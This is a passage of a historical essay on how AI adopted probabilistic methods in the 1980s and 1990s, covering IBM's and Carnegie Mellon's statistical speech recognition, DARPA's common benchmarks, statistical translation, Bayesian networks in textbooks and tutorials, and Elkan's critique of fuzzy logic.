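If someone had labelled every hundredth of a second as consonant or vowel, the probabilities would be simple counts. Nobody had, but the researchers did know which words each speaker had read. The forward-backward algorithm, which comes from Baum's theory, needs only the recordings and the words:

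1. Start with rough guesses for all the probabilities.
2. Use them to calculate how probable each state is at each moment, given the whole recording.
3. Count each moment fractionally. In the example, the state at the hiss is a consonant with probability 49% and a vowel with probability 51%, so the algorithm adds 0.49 to the count of consonant hisses and 0.51 to the count of vowel hisses.
4. Turn the counts into new probabilities and repeat.

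Each round of training makes the recordings at least as probable as before, but the process can settle on a solution that is not the best overall. To train on a whole sentence, the program joins the models of its sounds into words and the words into one long chain, so nobody has to mark where one word ends and the next begins.

IBM's first speech recognition experiments used an artificial grammar, which produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol", so the probabilities were known exactly. In about 1978 the group moved on to real office correspondence with a 5,000-word vocabulary. Stan Petrick, a linguist on the project, had told them, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but never did. The group's language model instead estimated the probability of each word from the two before it, using counts of three-word sequences (trigrams) in a collection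 of text.

Many valid trigrams never occur in the training text. A simple count gives them a probability of zero, so the recogniser cannot get them right. IBM's group therefore mixed three estimates, based on the previous two words, the previous word alone, and the word's overall frequency. Suppose "arrive" never follows "casualty reports" in the text, but follows "reports" 2% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. The group also used data to choose the best weights.

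By 1984 the resulting system, Tangora, could transcribe sentences at close to the speed of speech. It had to learn each user's voice first, and the user had to pause between words.

### Sphinx

Kai-Fu Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, removed both restrictions in 1988 with Sphinx, which recognised continuous speech from people it had never heard before. Its vocabulary was about 1,000 words, for questions about naval ships. Linguistic Data Consortium's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)* describes its test on 150 sentences from 15 speakers under three conditions. In the first, any word could follow any other; in the second, a grammar listed which words could follow each word; in the third, the grammar also had probabilities.

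These conditions differ in perplexity, which measures how hard it is to guess the next word. A perplexity of 60 means that guessing is as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (1990) reports word accuracies of 71% at a perplexity of 997, 94% at 60 and 96% at 20. The 71% is slightly inflated because, in the test without a grammar, the scorers accepted words that sound the same as the correct ones.

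Lee, Hon and Hwang (1989), in *Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System*, then measured how much each improvement contributed on the same 150 sentences:

| Version, each row adding to the one before | No grammar | Word-pair grammar |
|---|---|---|
| One set of sound symbols | 25.8% | 58.1% |
| Three sets, to include loudness and change over time | 45.3% | 84.4% |
| Typical lengths of words | 49.6% | 83.8% |
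| Separate models for short words and phrases, such as "of the" | 59.2% | 88.4% |
| Models of each sound that depend on its neighbours | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| The same across word boundaries | 77.9% | 95.5% |
| Further training on the system's own mistakes | 81.9% | 96.2% |

Repeated tests on the same sentences can make a system seem more accurate than it is, so Lee and colleagues also tested theirs on new sentences in February 1989. Its accuracy was 76.4% without a grammar and 93.9% with one. With the grammar, it made 6.1 errors per 100 words, compared with 3.8 on the earlier sentences.

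Most rows of the table reflect knowledge of phonetics. The researchers knew that a vowel sounds different after a "p" than after an "s", and that people slur short words. They used this knowledge to decide which distinctions the model should make, then estimated its parameters from data. Designers of Bayesian networks likewise chose the arrows first and filled in the probabilities afterwards.

The amount of training data limited how many distinctions a speech recognizer could make. Sphinx trained on 4,200 sentences from 105 speakers. If a sentence lasts three seconds, that is about 1.3 million frames of speech, each represented by three symbols. A basic model of 48 speech sounds needs about 110,000 probabilities, which leaves more than thirty symbols for each. But the vocabulary contained 7,057 combinations of a sound with its two neighbours, including those across word boundaries. Lee merged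 similar combinations into 1,000 models, which still needed over two million probabilities. That left fewer than two symbols for each, well short of the ten cases per number in Cheeseman's rule of thumb. Lee therefore blended the detailed models with the basic ones, as IBM had done with its trigrams. He found that the best number of models rose with the amount of training data.

### The same test for everyone

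In 1986 Charles Wayne started a speech programme at DARPA in which every group would work on the same task with the same data and the same measure of success. Price, Fisher and Bernstein describe the data for the naval task, which consisted of over 21,000 sentences recorded from 160 people, with separate portions for training and testing. Sphinx's test sentences came from this collection.

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the first round. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, chose 100 sentences for systems that had to handle any speaker and another 100 for systems trained on a single speaker. Nobody could adjust a system to the test sentences through repeated runs. But each site still used its own scoring software, and some groups had fitted their grammars to a list of 2,200 sentences that included the test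 material. Visitors also read sentences to the systems in person, and the systems processed only three to five sentences in half an hour.

Liberman thinks DARPA's first motive was to reassure sceptics who remembered Pierce's accusations. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests felt like being back in kindergarten. But the tests let newcomers join without collecting their own data and gave DARPA evidence of steady progress to justify further funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, go further and say that no other kind of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

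The tests also made it hard to defend a method that scored worse. *Acoustic Modeling for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (1989) reports that several systems had reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the 1,000-word task at a perplexity of about 60, and it lists hidden Markov models first among the reasons. BBN, which had built HWIM in the 1970s, was using them by then.

Green reports Li's less flattering explanation that statistical methods spread because they produced the systems that were easiest to test, and not simply the best ones. This is somewhat convincing for tasks that depend on meaning, where a single score can miss what matters, but less so for dictation, where the number of wrong words is very close to what users care about.

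### From speech to text

Researchers who worked on written language had mostly followed the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued in 1957 against statistical models of grammar. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse are nonsensical and ungrammatical. Since neither sequence had ever occurred in English, he said, any statistical model would rule out both equally. Liberman notes that this is not true of all statistical models. A model can estimate probabilities for classes of words, and the order adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb is much more common than its reverse.

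Chomsky had a better argument about memory. In "The man who said that the trains were late is arriving today", the verb "is" has to agree with "man", and any number of words can come between them. A trigram model predicts each word from only the two before it. Hidden Markov models can carry information further, but they have a fixed number of states, and Chomsky proved that no such system can handle sentences nested inside one another to any depth. Kenneth Church, a leader of the statistical revival, accepts the proof in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), but replies that attempts to capture rare long-distance links tended to break more cases than they fixed.

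Church had at first opposed using probability. Liberman remembers suggesting in the late 1970s that Church add probabilities to his grammar of speech sounds. Church replied by quoting one of his professors in MIT's AI laboratory: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake."

In 1988 Church presented a program that labelled each word in a text with its part of speech. Bahl and Mercer, at IBM, had shown in 1976 how to do this with a hidden Markov model, in which the hidden states are parts of speech and the observations are words. In an example with invented numbers, the word after "the" is a noun 60% of the time and a verb 0.1% of the time, and "saw" makes up 0.01% of nouns and 0.1% of verbs. For "the saw", multiplying these probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.0001 for the noun and 0.001 × 0.001 for the verb, so the noun is 60 times as probable, even though "saw" is more common as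 a verb.

Colleagues had told Church that this problem was already solved, along with the rest of syntax, and he was nervous about presenting his work. He found that the audience welcomed a modest program that worked and could pass a proper test. He says the mood had changed because far more text was available on computers, funding for AI had collapsed, and researchers were ready for simpler problems that they could solve.

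In 1987 IBM began its next project, translation from French to English. Jelinek's group reused the noisy-channel formula, treating a French sentence as an English one distorted in transmission and looking for the English sentence that maximised P(French given English) × P(English). The data came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which were published in both languages.

The parliamentary records showed which sentences matched but not which words. IBM could learn the word pairs with the same kind of fractional counting as in speech. Suppose the records contained only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first, each French word is equally likely to come from either English word in its pair. Over the two pairs, "the" collects one count for "la", half for "maison" and half for "fleur", so the probability that it translates as "la" is 50%.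 "Maison" now looks more likely to come from "house", whose counts are split between only two French words. In the next round the probability of "la" rises to 60%, and it approaches 100% with further rounds.

The group submitted its first results to a 1988 conference, where an anonymous reviewer rejected them, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science." The reviewer claimed that the field had recognised the statistical approach to translation as a mistake by 1950. The group published its work in 1990 and a full mathematical treatment in 1993. Green, following Li, explains that statistical translation caused more anger than statistical speech recognition because speech recognition dealt with sound, so people could regard the absence of linguistics as an engineering matter. Translation dealt with meaning, and the system's designers did not even speak French, although Jelinek recalls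 that four of them took a two-week course.

IBM's researchers were less hostile to grammar than their reputation suggests. Jelinek writes that they were "sure" a grammatical model would beat trigrams. In 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of many English sentences, so that a program could learn grammar by counting.

Opponents came to accept the statistical approach over several years. The computational linguist Bob Moore recalls in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that he heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was certain the approach could not be useful. Regular meetings with Jelinek, many of them organised by DARPA, gradually changed his mind. Church and Liberman write in *Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) that the field's main conferences had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. Green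 notes that neural networks have since overtaken these statistical models.

### Two movements with little contact

Speech researchers and the builders of Bayesian networks used closely related mathematics. A hidden Markov model is a Bayesian network in which each state has an arrow to the next state and another to the sound it produces. This network has no loops, so Pearl's message passing gives the same probabilities as the forward-backward algorithm. His method for finding the most probable combination of values, like the Viterbi search, finds the most probable sequence of states.

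Yet the participants describe hardly any contact in the 1980s. Jelinek and Liberman both trace the statistical approach to Claude Shannon's information theory, and neither mentions Bayesian networks. Church traces it to the 1950s and credits its revival to IBM and Bell Laboratories. Memoirs can leave out a conversation or a borrowed paper, but at least one of the three would probably have mentioned a major influence from Pearl.

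Speech research may have influenced Pearl indirectly through Hearsay-II, the kind of system that hidden Markov models displaced. Erman and colleagues list Rumelhart's model of human reading among the projects that reused Hearsay-II's structure. Pearl started from Rumelhart's work on reading when he looked for a way to send evidence in both directions.

The two groups also needed different methods. A trigram model with a 5,000-word vocabulary has 125 billion possible entries, so IBM could not have obtained them from an expert, while Heckerman collected Pathfinder's 13,736 probabilities from Nathwani in 39 hours. Medical researchers often had a willing specialist but few usable records, so the speech researchers' methods for learning probabilities were of limited use to them until they had more data.

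## Textbooks, tutorials and the spread of the new view

In 1990 a student could finish an AI course without hearing of a Bayesian network or a hidden Markov model. The standard textbooks were mostly about search, logic and rules, and their authors changed them slowly. Elaine Rich's *Artificial Intelligence* (1983) and Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson's *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) came out before anyone had built a large probabilistic expert system. Rich revised her book with Kevin Knight in 1991, and Patrick Winston of MIT published a third edition of his *Artificial Intelligence* in 1992. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* followed in 1995 and became the standard text at many universities.

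| Textbook | Space for uncertainty | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rich (1983) | Part of one chapter | Probability and non-monotonic logic, as departures from ordinary logic |
| Genesereth and Nilsson (1987) | One chapter of 13 | Probabilities attached to sentences of logic |
| Rich and Knight (1991) | One chapter on statistical methods, after one on non-monotonic reasoning | Bayes' rule, certainty factors, Bayesian networks, belief functions and fuzzy logic |
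| Winston (1992) | Part of one chapter | Upper and lower bounds on probabilities, passed through a network of opinions |
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | Four chapters of 27 | Probability, Bayesian networks and decisions, with a short section on the rivals |

Winston's textbook came out four years after Pearl's book on Bayesian networks but left them out. Rich and Knight included them as one of five methods for handling uncertainty. Russell and Norvig made probability the normal method and treated the others as alternatives to it. Even so, they gave logic and logical planning eight chapters and uncertainty four.

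Rich and Knight defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better, which leaves the choice of method open. Russell and Norvig instead organised their book around rational agents, programs that perceive their surroundings and choose the action with the best expected outcome, given what they know. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent needs probabilities and utilities to make that choice, so this definition makes decision theory central to AI.

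Russell and Norvig introduced uncertainty with a dentist who tries to write a rule that toothache means a cavity. The rule is false, because gum disease and abscesses also cause toothache, and the list of exceptions never ends. The reverse rule is also false, because not every cavity hurts. Completing the list would take too much work, medicine has no complete theory of teeth, and the dentist has not run every possible test on this patient. Probability summarises what the dentist leaves out. In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes had used a similar endless list, of reasons why a telephone call might fail, in their case against probability.

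In the second edition (2003), the part on uncertainty grew to five chapters. A new chapter on reasoning over time presented hidden Markov models as a kind of Bayesian network and applied them to speech. It brought together work that speech researchers and the builders of Bayesian networks had done in the 1980s with little contact between them.

### Pearl's book and Charniak's tutorial

Before 1995, the main place to learn the new methods was Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Pearl wrote it for both AI researchers and probabilists. In the preface, which Horvitz quotes, he told the researchers that they could take an earnest look at probability "now that it is phrased in their language", and hoped that the problems of AI would challenge the probabilists. The book contains proofs as well as stories about burglar alarms and wet pavements. Pearl apologised for some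 of his speculation about how people think, but did not want to deny readers the excitement that had led him to the work.

Pearl's book was more complete than accessible, although the publisher's summary calls it "a complete and accessible account". Nilsson, who admires Pearl, says that readers must be mathematically proficient to benefit from Pearl's work, and that some critics accused him of "substituting mathematics for clarity". At about the same time, Richard Neapolitan, a mathematician at Northeastern Illinois University, published another textbook, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Expert Systems*. It too gave definitions, theorems and algorithms for inference, and it covered influence diagrams. The two books gave specialists a common reference. In a 1992 paper on learning Bayesian networks from data, Greg Cooper and Edward Herskovits credited both books with formalizing the theory of such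 networks.

In the winter of 1991, Eugene Charniak, an AI researcher at Brown University who worked on language, published *Bayesian Networks without Tears* in *AI Magazine*, which went to members of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He wrote that Bayesian networks had become to researchers on uncertainty what resolution, the standard method for proving theorems by computer, was to researchers on logic. But the ideas "have not spread much beyond the research community responsible for them", and he thought this was probably because the mathematics made them hard to understand.

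His article assumed only as much probability as a general AI textbook of 1985 had taught, and he started from an everyday problem. Charniak comes home at night and wants to know whether his family is out before he tries the doors. His wife often turns on an outdoor light when she leaves, but sometimes turns it on because she is expecting a guest. The dog goes into the back yard when nobody is home, or when she has bowel trouble, and he can usually hear her barking from there:

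light on ← family out → dog out ← bowel trouble

dog out → barking

If the light is on but he hears no barking, the evidence conflicts, and a pair of if-then rules gives no answer. With Charniak's numbers, the family is out on 15% of evenings. The light is on for 60% of those evenings and 5% of the others, so seeing it raises the probability that they are out to 68%. The tables imply that he hears nothing 37% of the time when they are out and 78% when they are in, so the silence lowers the probability to 50%. Barking would have raised it to 86%.

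Charniak's network, like the Holmes network, needs ten numbers instead of 31. He also gave three harmless-looking probabilities that together would make an event about 117% probable. The tables of a Bayesian network prevent such conflicts.

Researchers then used several names for the diagrams, including belief networks, knowledge maps and probabilistic causal networks. Charniak chose Pearl's term because it did not commit him to saying whether the arrows stood for beliefs or causes. He also warned that some networks with only tens of variables took too long to calculate, though others with thousands were manageable.

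### Probability at a general AI conference

The programme of AAAI's 1990 conference partly supports Charniak's complaint. AAAI accepted about 160 of 926 submissions. dblp's *8th AAAI 1990* lists four papers in a session called "Evidential Reasoning" and four in one called "Representation and Uncertainty". Seven papers in other sessions have titles that suggest probability or uncertainty. That makes about 15 papers, fewer than one in ten of those accepted, and some of them were about belief functions.

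Counting titles is crude, because an author may use probability without mentioning it in the title. The topics of the seven other papers are more informative. Two were about planning, three about learning from examples, one about parsing English and one about robot navigation, so probability was already reaching people who did not study uncertainty for its own sake. Pearl co-wrote three papers at the conference, each in a different session. One of them used maximum entropy to explain default reasoning, a subject that belonged to the logicians. Charniak and Solomon Shimony gave a probabilistic meaning to the costs that some programs attached to competing explanations, much as Heckerman had done for certainty factors.

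The conference was also divided between formal work and work on systems, which affected how a new method could win people over. Paul Cohen, who had proposed endorsements as an alternative to numbers in 1983, sorted 149 of the conference's papers by method in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991). He found that 104 presented formal models or algorithms, 37 described systems, and only 8 did both. The formal papers mostly used toy examples or none. The papers about systems rarely gave any reason to expect the system to work, and only 43% analysed it. Overall, 30% of the papers demonstrated performance and 17% stated a hypothesis or prediction.

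One person classified all the papers and nobody checked the judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain. Cohen was also not counting probabilistic papers. But his figures show how unusual Pathfinder was, because Heckerman had a formal theory, a working system, and an experiment that compared several methods on the same patients.

In 1997 Neufeld, who worked on uncertainty himself, wrote that probabilistic AI had "entered the AI mainstream", and that Bayesian networks were especially noticeable there. He cited the several chapters in Russell and Norvig as evidence. He added that many AI researchers still did not know the full range of work on uncertainty, and that learning models from data had perhaps become mainstream only recently. He thought one could now see uncertain reasoning as the foundation of AI instead of a branch of it.

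### Fuzzy control

Fuzzy logic succeeded commercially in the same years, mostly outside AI. According to Scientific American's *What is 'fuzzy logic'?*, fuzzy control became a huge industry in Japan and elsewhere in the 1980s, with uses in vacuum cleaners, microwave ovens and video cameras.

A fuzzy controller turns a few rough rules into smooth behaviour. Suppose a heater has the rules "if the room is cold, run at full power" and "if the room is warm, switch off". At 17 degrees the room might be cold to degree 0.75 and warm to degree 0.25. The controller averages the two instructions with these weights, so the heater runs at 75% power. As the room warms up, the power falls gradually. An engineer can write such rules without a mathematical model of the room, then adjust the numbers until the heater works well.

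Charles Elkan, of the University of California, San Diego, asked what this success showed about fuzzy logic as a way of reasoning. He presented *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1993) at the AAAI conference. In August 1994 the magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a revised version (Elkan, 1994) with replies from 22 people, including Zadeh, and Elkan's answer.

Elkan had searched databases of more than 1.3 million technical papers and found no report of an expert system in real use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Almost all the successful applications of fuzzy logic were controllers. These typically had fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20, and their rules went directly from sensor readings to settings without using one another's conclusions. Engineers or learning programs tuned the controllers' numbers by trial. Elkan thought these features explained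 the success, and that other methods combining rules with adjustable numbers would have done as well.

He also showed how fuzzy logic can contradict itself. In ordinary logic, these two statements are true in exactly the same cases:

1. It is not the case that the boiler is hot and the pressure is not high.
2. Either the pressure is high, or the boiler is not hot and the pressure is not high.

Fuzzy logic takes the smaller degree of truth for "and", the larger for "or", and 1 minus the degree for "not". In classical logic, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B or (not A and not B)". If A is "the boiler is hot", true to degree 0.2, and B is "the pressure is high", true to degree 0.4, fuzzy logic gives the first form a degree of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It gives the second the larger of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.6. Elkan proved that if the two forms must always agree, fuzzy logic can have only two degrees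 of truth.

Zadeh replied that the equivalence was a disguised form of the law of the excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Fuzzy logic rejects this law, so it has no reason to accept the equivalence. This is a good mathematical answer, but Elkan responded that in practice programmers routinely rewrite rules into equivalent forms to make a program faster, and could easily use this equivalence without noticing. B. Chandrasekaran thought it formally reasonable for fuzzy logicians to give up the usual equivalences, but expected a system without them to be hard to work with.

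Elkan also gave an example about melons. Suppose the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The fuzzy rule for "and" then gives 0.5 for its being a watermelon. But in a pile of mixed melons each sign makes the other more likely, so the figure should be higher. No fixed formula for "and" can allow for this, because the answer depends on how the two signs are related. Elkan noted that this conclusion was not new and cited Pearl's book. Zadeh agreed that rules with probabilities attached cannot be combined without assumptions about independence, but he treated this as a weakness of probability.

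Hamid Berenji, who worked on fuzzy control at NASA, argued that Elkan had cause and effect backwards. He said controllers needed few rules because each fuzzy term covered a wide range of readings and the controller could blend neighbouring rules. Berenji also cited newer controllers with several levels of reasoning, including one for a helicopter. Elkan accepted that blending was an important advantage, but doubted that it would save many rules when a problem had many variables.

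Zadeh named three working expert systems that used fuzzy logic. Elkan checked and found that the best known, a medical program called Cadiag-2, was still in clinical trials. Another was a programming language, and the third, for trading shares, had only been tested. This suggested that in 1994 fuzzy expert systems had no equivalent of Intellipath, though it did not show that they could not work.

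The technical dispute went on for years. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejected Elkan's argument because he saw no sound distinction between controllers and expert systems. But he held that supporters of fuzzy logic still had to explain why it was the right tool for vagueness and uncertainty.

Chandrasekaran thought Elkan's main point applied much more widely, and that a program's success at a task is not necessarily due to the method its designers used. He recalled MYCIN, for which "the fine structure of uncertainty didn't really matter", and said the same caution applied to belief networks. Pathfinder's history partly supports him, because even the simple Bayes version usually chose the best diagnosis. Much of the program's success therefore came from Nathwani's knowledge of lymph nodes.

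### How participants explain the change

The people who made the change have written most of its history. Van der Gaag, whose 1989 tutorial was one of the earliest accounts, wrote that AI researchers had lost interest in probability after methods such as certainty factors appeared, and that those methods had proved disappointing on theoretical grounds.

In a 1993 article that Nilsson quotes, Pearl emphasized instead that networks had won acceptance in practical systems because of their "conversion … to mathematically defined objects". For years AI researchers had drawn networks of concepts and rules in which readers often had to guess what an arrow meant, whereas the arrows of a Bayesian network have an exact meaning. Nilsson, who had helped to design PROSPECTOR's method and had written a textbook on logic, agreed that AI now depended on deep mathematics, and credited Pearl among others.

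Charniak thought the mathematics had slowed the spread of probabilistic methods, while Pearl thought it had made their acceptance possible. Both could be right, since people building systems benefited from calculations that could not contradict themselves, but readers who were only curious needed Charniak's story about the dog.

Looking back in 2023, Heckerman writes that conditional independence is "largely responsible" for AI's adoption of probability, because it made probability practical. He thinks diagrams worked because people naturally think in terms of cause and effect, and he also credits successful expert systems, including those of his own companies. He writes that AI accepted probability gradually over about six years from the early 1980s, but Charniak's 1991 complaint suggests that this was true mainly of the people around Heckerman.

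Heckerman also suggests that the change took so long because, although the argument from Cox's theorem was available by 1955, there was no email or social media to spread it. This is the least convincing part of his account, because MYCIN's designers knew the literature on probability and first planned to use Bayes' rule. They gave it up for practical reasons, which Cox's theorem does not address.

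In *AI's Hall of Fame* (Wang, 2011), a magazine feature honouring leading researchers, Horvitz described a "25-year rolling revolution" with Pearl at its forefront. In 2012 he joked that someone from the first UAI meeting who visited a present-day AAAI or IJCAI conference would think UAI had become much larger.

In their chapter on history, Russell and Norvig treat the adoption of probability as part of a wider change. They describe AI after about 1987 as adopting the methods of science, with researchers building on existing theories and supporting their claims with proofs or experiments. In their view, AI had begun partly as a rebellion against fields such as statistics and control theory, which its researchers were now coming to accept. They credit Cheeseman's 1985 article with reviving interest in probability and Pearl's book with winning it new acceptance. Cohen's survey suggests that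 the turn to experiments was still at an early stage in 1990.

These accounts all come from the winning side. Pearl, Heckerman and Horvitz were describing their own achievement, Nilsson was writing in a volume in Pearl's honour, and Russell has written with Pearl about Bayesian networks. Their explanations therefore emphasise the quality of the ideas. Zadeh, on the losing side, predicted in 1994 that sceptics of fuzzy logic would one day find it hard to understand why they had doubted it.

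Historians and philosophers have written less. Cussens (2014), in *Probability, uncertainty and artificial intelligence*, cites a study by Carlotta Piscopo and Mauro Birattari of the criticisms that AI researchers had made of probability. Piscopo and Birattari argued that the technical objections had all been answered, leaving only the objection that probability is the wrong kind of thing to represent some uncertainty. They called this a metaphysical claim and did not think it a conclusive argument against probability. This last objection helps explain why Zadeh and Shafer did not change their minds when better algorithms appeared. Li's history of speech recognition gives more weight to institutions, especially the sponsors who wanted systems they could test.

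### Money and machines

Other possible causes have little to do with the merits of probability. The expert-system industry went into a slump after 1987. Companies had bought costly computers designed for Lisp, AI's main programming language, and that market collapsed when ordinary workstations became fast enough to replace them. Firms also found large sets of rules hard to maintain. By 1994 Elkan could state as common knowledge that a rule base becomes harder to maintain as it grows, and that a system may draw the wrong conclusion if a rule lacks one piece of knowledge.

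The slump came too late to have started the change, since Pearl published his first paper on the subject in 1982 and the first UAI meeting was in 1985. But it may have made the change easier by damaging the reputation of the main alternative. The clearest evidence comes from language research, where Church remembers that the collapse in AI funding made people willing to try simpler problems they could solve.

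Funding also favoured some probabilistic projects directly. The European ESPRIT programme paid for MUNIN and the software that became HUGIN, and DARPA's common tests rewarded the speech groups whose error rates fell. Cheaper computers made commercial products such as Intellipath possible, because pathologists could run it on a personal computer. They helped speech recognition even more, because training a model meant processing hours of recordings many times. Heckerman's account of how AI came to accept probability mentions neither the slump nor the price of computers.
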